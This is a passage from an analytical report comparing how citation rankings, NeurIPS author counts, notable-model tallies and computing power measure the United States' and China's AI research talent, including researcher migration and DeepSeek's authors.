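| Carnegie Endowment | Over 10,000 NeurIPS authors | Current employer | 2025 | 34% | 41% |
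| Carnegie Endowment | Over 10,000 NeurIPS authors | First degree | 2025 | 13% | 57% |
| Stanford HAI | Citations of AI papers in English | Authors' institutions | 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Stanford HAI | The 100 most-cited AI papers | Authors' institutions | 2024 | 46 papers | 41 papers |

Most of the MacroPolo percentages in the table come from Sheehan and Zhuang. The American share by origin for 2022 comes from Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*.

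AMiner's and MacroPolo's figures were similar at first. The 2020 edition of AMiner's AI 2000 gave the United States 62 percent and China 10 percent, close to MacroPolo's 59 and 11 percent for 2019. By 2022 MacroPolo's figures were 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China, while the American lead in AMiner's data had hardly changed. Rapid improvement in China would explain this difference, because AI 2000 uses a ten-year window and MacroPolo covers one conference in one year.

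### Where NeurIPS authors work and where they come from

MacroPolo sampled NeurIPS authors, 675 of them in 2019, and looked up where each had studied and worked. It treated them as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers because the conference accepted 21.6 percent of submissions in 2019 and 25.6 percent in 2022. A student with a first accepted paper counts as much as Geoffrey Hinton. The tracker therefore includes new researchers years before AI 2000 can, but it gives a minor paper the same weight as one that changed the field.

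Counting researchers by origin instead of workplace reverses the ranking for 2019. By workplace, the United States led China by more than five to one. By origin, China led by 29 percent to 20. Of the researchers with a first degree from China, 56 percent were studying or working at American institutions and 37 percent at Chinese ones. A count by origin mostly measures what a country's schools and universities produce, while a count by workplace measures which country's laboratories benefit. AMiner publishes only counts by workplace, apart from its rough count of ethnic Chinese scholars.

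A researcher's "workplace" can mean the country where they work or the country where their employer has its headquarters. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a study of the 2018 conference, used the headquarters, so it counted a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment kept MacroPolo's method for 2025. If that includes the headquarters rule, the share of researchers who physically work in China is probably a little higher than 41 percent.

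The Carnegie sample is much larger than MacroPolo's. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and the study covers about 40 percent of those authors. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the data came from career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions. AI tools helped process the histories, and people checked the results. The sample is too large for chance to explain China's lead of seven percentage points, but the result could still be somewhat off if researchers in one country fill in their profiles more completely than those in the other.

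The size of the change since 2022 is less certain. The Carnegie Endowment gives the United States 46 percent and China 27 percent for that year, while Sheehan and Zhuang give 42 and 28 percent. The American share therefore fell by either 12 or 8 points. In both sets of figures, China moved from well behind the United States to ahead of it in three years.

NeurIPS also accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. The study calls its authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, but that overstates how selective a group of more than 25,000 people is. Some of China's gain may have come from the conference admitting a broader range of researchers, because the American lead has usually been larger at the very top. At the 2018 conference, about a quarter of all authors were Chinese-born, and a third of those worked for Chinese institutions. But only ten of the 113 authors whose papers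 were chosen for oral presentation were Chinese-born, and MacroPolo found that all ten worked at American institutions or were about to. In 2022 the United States was still by far the leading workplace for MacroPolo's most elite group, roughly the top 2 percent.

### Are Chinese researchers leaving the United States?

China's rise at NeurIPS seems to have come mainly from researchers who never left the country. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the share of Chinese-origin authors who work in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. Chinese-origin authors made up 57 percent of all authors in 2025, so those working in China were about 39 percent of the total, or nearly all of the 41 percent who worked in China. By the same calculation, only about a third of the authors working in the United States had taken their first degree there.

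Sheehan and Zhuang checked whether Chinese researchers already in the United States had returned to China. MacroPolo's 2019 sample contained 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 of them still worked for American institutions (41 at companies and 40 as professors), ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. This is good evidence that established researchers mostly stayed, but the sample is small, and everyone in it had arrived by 2019, so it doesn't show whether younger researchers still want to come.

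The United States still attracts researchers. The Carnegie Endowment calculated a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. There were 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. More researchers now work in China than in the United States, despite China's net loss, because China now produces so many.

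An independent count gives a similar result for researchers' origins. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports, citing data in *The Economist*, that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China.

An unsigned "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, posted on a MacroPolo archive site, gives nearly the opposite result. It should not be quoted as MacroPolo's, because MacroPolo announced when it closed that it would publish no new work on its site. Version 3.0 puts the share of top China-educated researchers who work in China at 11 percent, down from 16 percent in 2019. The real tracker's figure for 2019 was 37 percent. The method is also hard to believe. It supposedly covers all the authors at three conferences, which together accepted 9,087 papers, but it includes only 4,622 researchers, or about one for every two papers.

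### The AI Index and its unknown countries

Stanford HAI takes English-language papers from OpenAlex and uses software to pick out those about AI, about 258,000 of them in 2024. It assigns papers to countries by the authors' institutions, and a paper with authors in both China and the United States counts once for each. OpenAlex's poor record at telling Chinese authors apart probably matters less here than it would in a ranking of scholars, because the institution usually comes from the paper itself. OpenAlex sometimes infers it from an author's other recent papers.

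China had 17.8 percent of the papers in 2024 and the United States had 7.3 percent. China's lead in citations was smaller, with 20.6 percent to the United States' 12.6 percent, while Europe had 19.5 percent. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers suggests that the average American paper received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

The country was unknown for 39.3 percent of the papers, a share almost four times the gap between China and the United States. These papers could reverse the ranking only if the American share of them exceeded the Chinese share by about 27 percentage points. That seems unlikely, since China leads by more than two to one among papers with a known country. But the unknown papers are not a random sample, and their share jumped in 2024, probably because the database changed. The American share of papers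 fell by three percentage points that year, and some or all of that fall may be due to missing records.

Among the 100 most-cited papers of each year, the United States still leads, though by less each year.

| Papers from | US papers in the top 100 | Chinese papers in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the top 100 papers in 2024, whereas AMiner includes it in China. Adding Hong Kong's papers to mainland China's would give China between 41 and 56, depending on how many of the 15 also have mainland authors. If at least six have none, China would be ahead of the US. The ranking may also change as the 2024 papers collect more citations.

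The Index's section on talent reports that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but the underlying data, from the firm Zeki, appear to leave out China. If so, the data can't show which of the two countries has more.

The pattern of China leading by broad measures and the United States by narrower ones is not new. CSET found that China published half as many papers as the United States among the world's top 5 percent by citations in 2010, and had matched it by 2019. But China still had only 31 percent of the papers at 13 top AI conferences in 2019, against 51 percent for the United States. A comparison of the two countries at the end of the 2010s could have shown a tie or a six-to-one American lead, depending on whether it counted the top 5 percent of papers or the entries in AI 2000.

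### Do Chinese researchers mostly cite each other?

Citations from a researcher's own country may reflect familiarity or professional ties as well as merit. In CSET's study, highly cited Chinese papers received 65 percent of their citations from within China, much more than China's share of the world's AI papers. American papers received more international citations, which CSET attributed to closer ties with other leading AI countries.

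This doesn't mean that Chinese citations are worthless or that anyone arranged them. Researchers cite work on their own topic, and the topics differ between the countries. CSET found China's top papers concentrated in areas such as computer vision, surveillance and industrial applications, and the American ones in deep-learning methods such as transformers, the design behind today's language models. A Chinese paper on surveillance would have many Chinese readers even if no one preferred research from their own country. Researchers elsewhere also favor domestic work, and Stanford HAI reports a strong home bias in AI patent citations in every country it examined.

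Home citations probably make China's 20.6 percent somewhat overstate its influence abroad. But they can't explain why China does so badly in AI 2000, because they would raise Chinese scholars' totals there too.

### Do citations track the ability to build AI?

Citations are useful evidence because they are public and go back decades, so an analyst can use the same method for 2010 and 2024. They also indicate the depth of a country's research, which a single successful product does not. Some highly cited researchers go on to build leading systems. Yang Zhilin was the lead author of widely cited papers while at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best open-weight models. Sheehan and Zhuang name Yang as one of the ten in their sample who moved to Chinese institutions.

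Citations also gave some warning of China's progress. CSET's finding of parity in highly cited papers by 2019 came years before Chinese companies began to rival American ones in language models. AI 2000's five-to-one ratio in 2022 gave much less reason to expect that rivalry.

One way to test whether citations show capability is to compare them with counts of notable models, the AI models that the research group Epoch AI lists as significant. The United States produced 50 of these in 2025 and China 30, according to Stanford HAI. This ratio of 1.7 to 1 is much closer to MacroPolo's count by workplace for 2022, which was 1.5 to 1, than to AMiner's 4.9 to 1. But the test isn't fully independent of citations, because Epoch AI chooses models by hand, partly for advances in performance or historical importance and partly for high citation rates. A country whose papers attract many citations therefore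 has an advantage in the count of models too. The count also gives every listed model the same weight, regardless of how capable it is.

The split between companies and universities is stronger evidence against using citations to measure capability, because companies build most notable models but produce a shrinking share of the most-cited papers. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, and universities working alone made one. In the same Stanford report, industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024.

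That drop somewhat exaggerates how far companies have withdrawn from research, because the count of six excludes papers that companies wrote with universities. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 papers in 2024. OpenAI is a clearer example of this withdrawal. It made 19 notable models in 2025, more than anyone else, but it isn't among the 15 organizations in Stanford's chart of highly cited papers. Companies are also secretive about the models themselves, and 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 came out without their training code.

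### What DeepSeek's authors show

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful case because its models surprised many people in January 2025. In April 2025, Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* examined the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. The 31 who had worked on all five averaged more than 1,500 citations each. They were not beginners, but the scholars on AMiner's 2021 list for computer vision averaged about 25,000. A list like AI 2000 would probably have missed nearly the whole team.

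The Hoover Institution (2026) update covers 356 authors across seven papers. The median number of citations rose from 249 to 681 in about a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's 2025 work. Much of this recognition came after the company had shown what it could do, so citations would have been a late sign of the team's importance.

Of the 271 authors with known careers, 145 had never had an affiliation outside China. Seventy percent of those who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China, which the study treats as a problem of American retention. That conclusion is weak because the study started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people working in the United States and found that 87 percent had stayed, which is much better evidence about retention.

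### Computing power and the quality of models

Building a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, which citation counts don't measure. The United States has more than ten times as many data centers as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. The American company Nvidia supplies over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, while China's Huawei has a small but growing share. American models have generally used more computing power in training than Chinese ones, although the recent figures are estimates because American companies don't report how much they use.

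Differences in computing power also show up in research. Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson (2026), in *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science*, tracked which scientific papers from 2012 to 2024 used foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. In 2024, China was well ahead of the United States both in using these models and in adapting them with further training. But the models in American papers were on average 2.2 times as large, and papers that used larger models tended to receive more citations. Better equipment may therefore explain part of the American lead in citations, but it can't explain all of it, because American papers also had more impact when the models were similar in size.

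The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much narrower than the gap in AI 2000. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American company releases a new leading model every few months, and a Chinese open-weight model soon comes close to it. China has kept this up with far less computing power.
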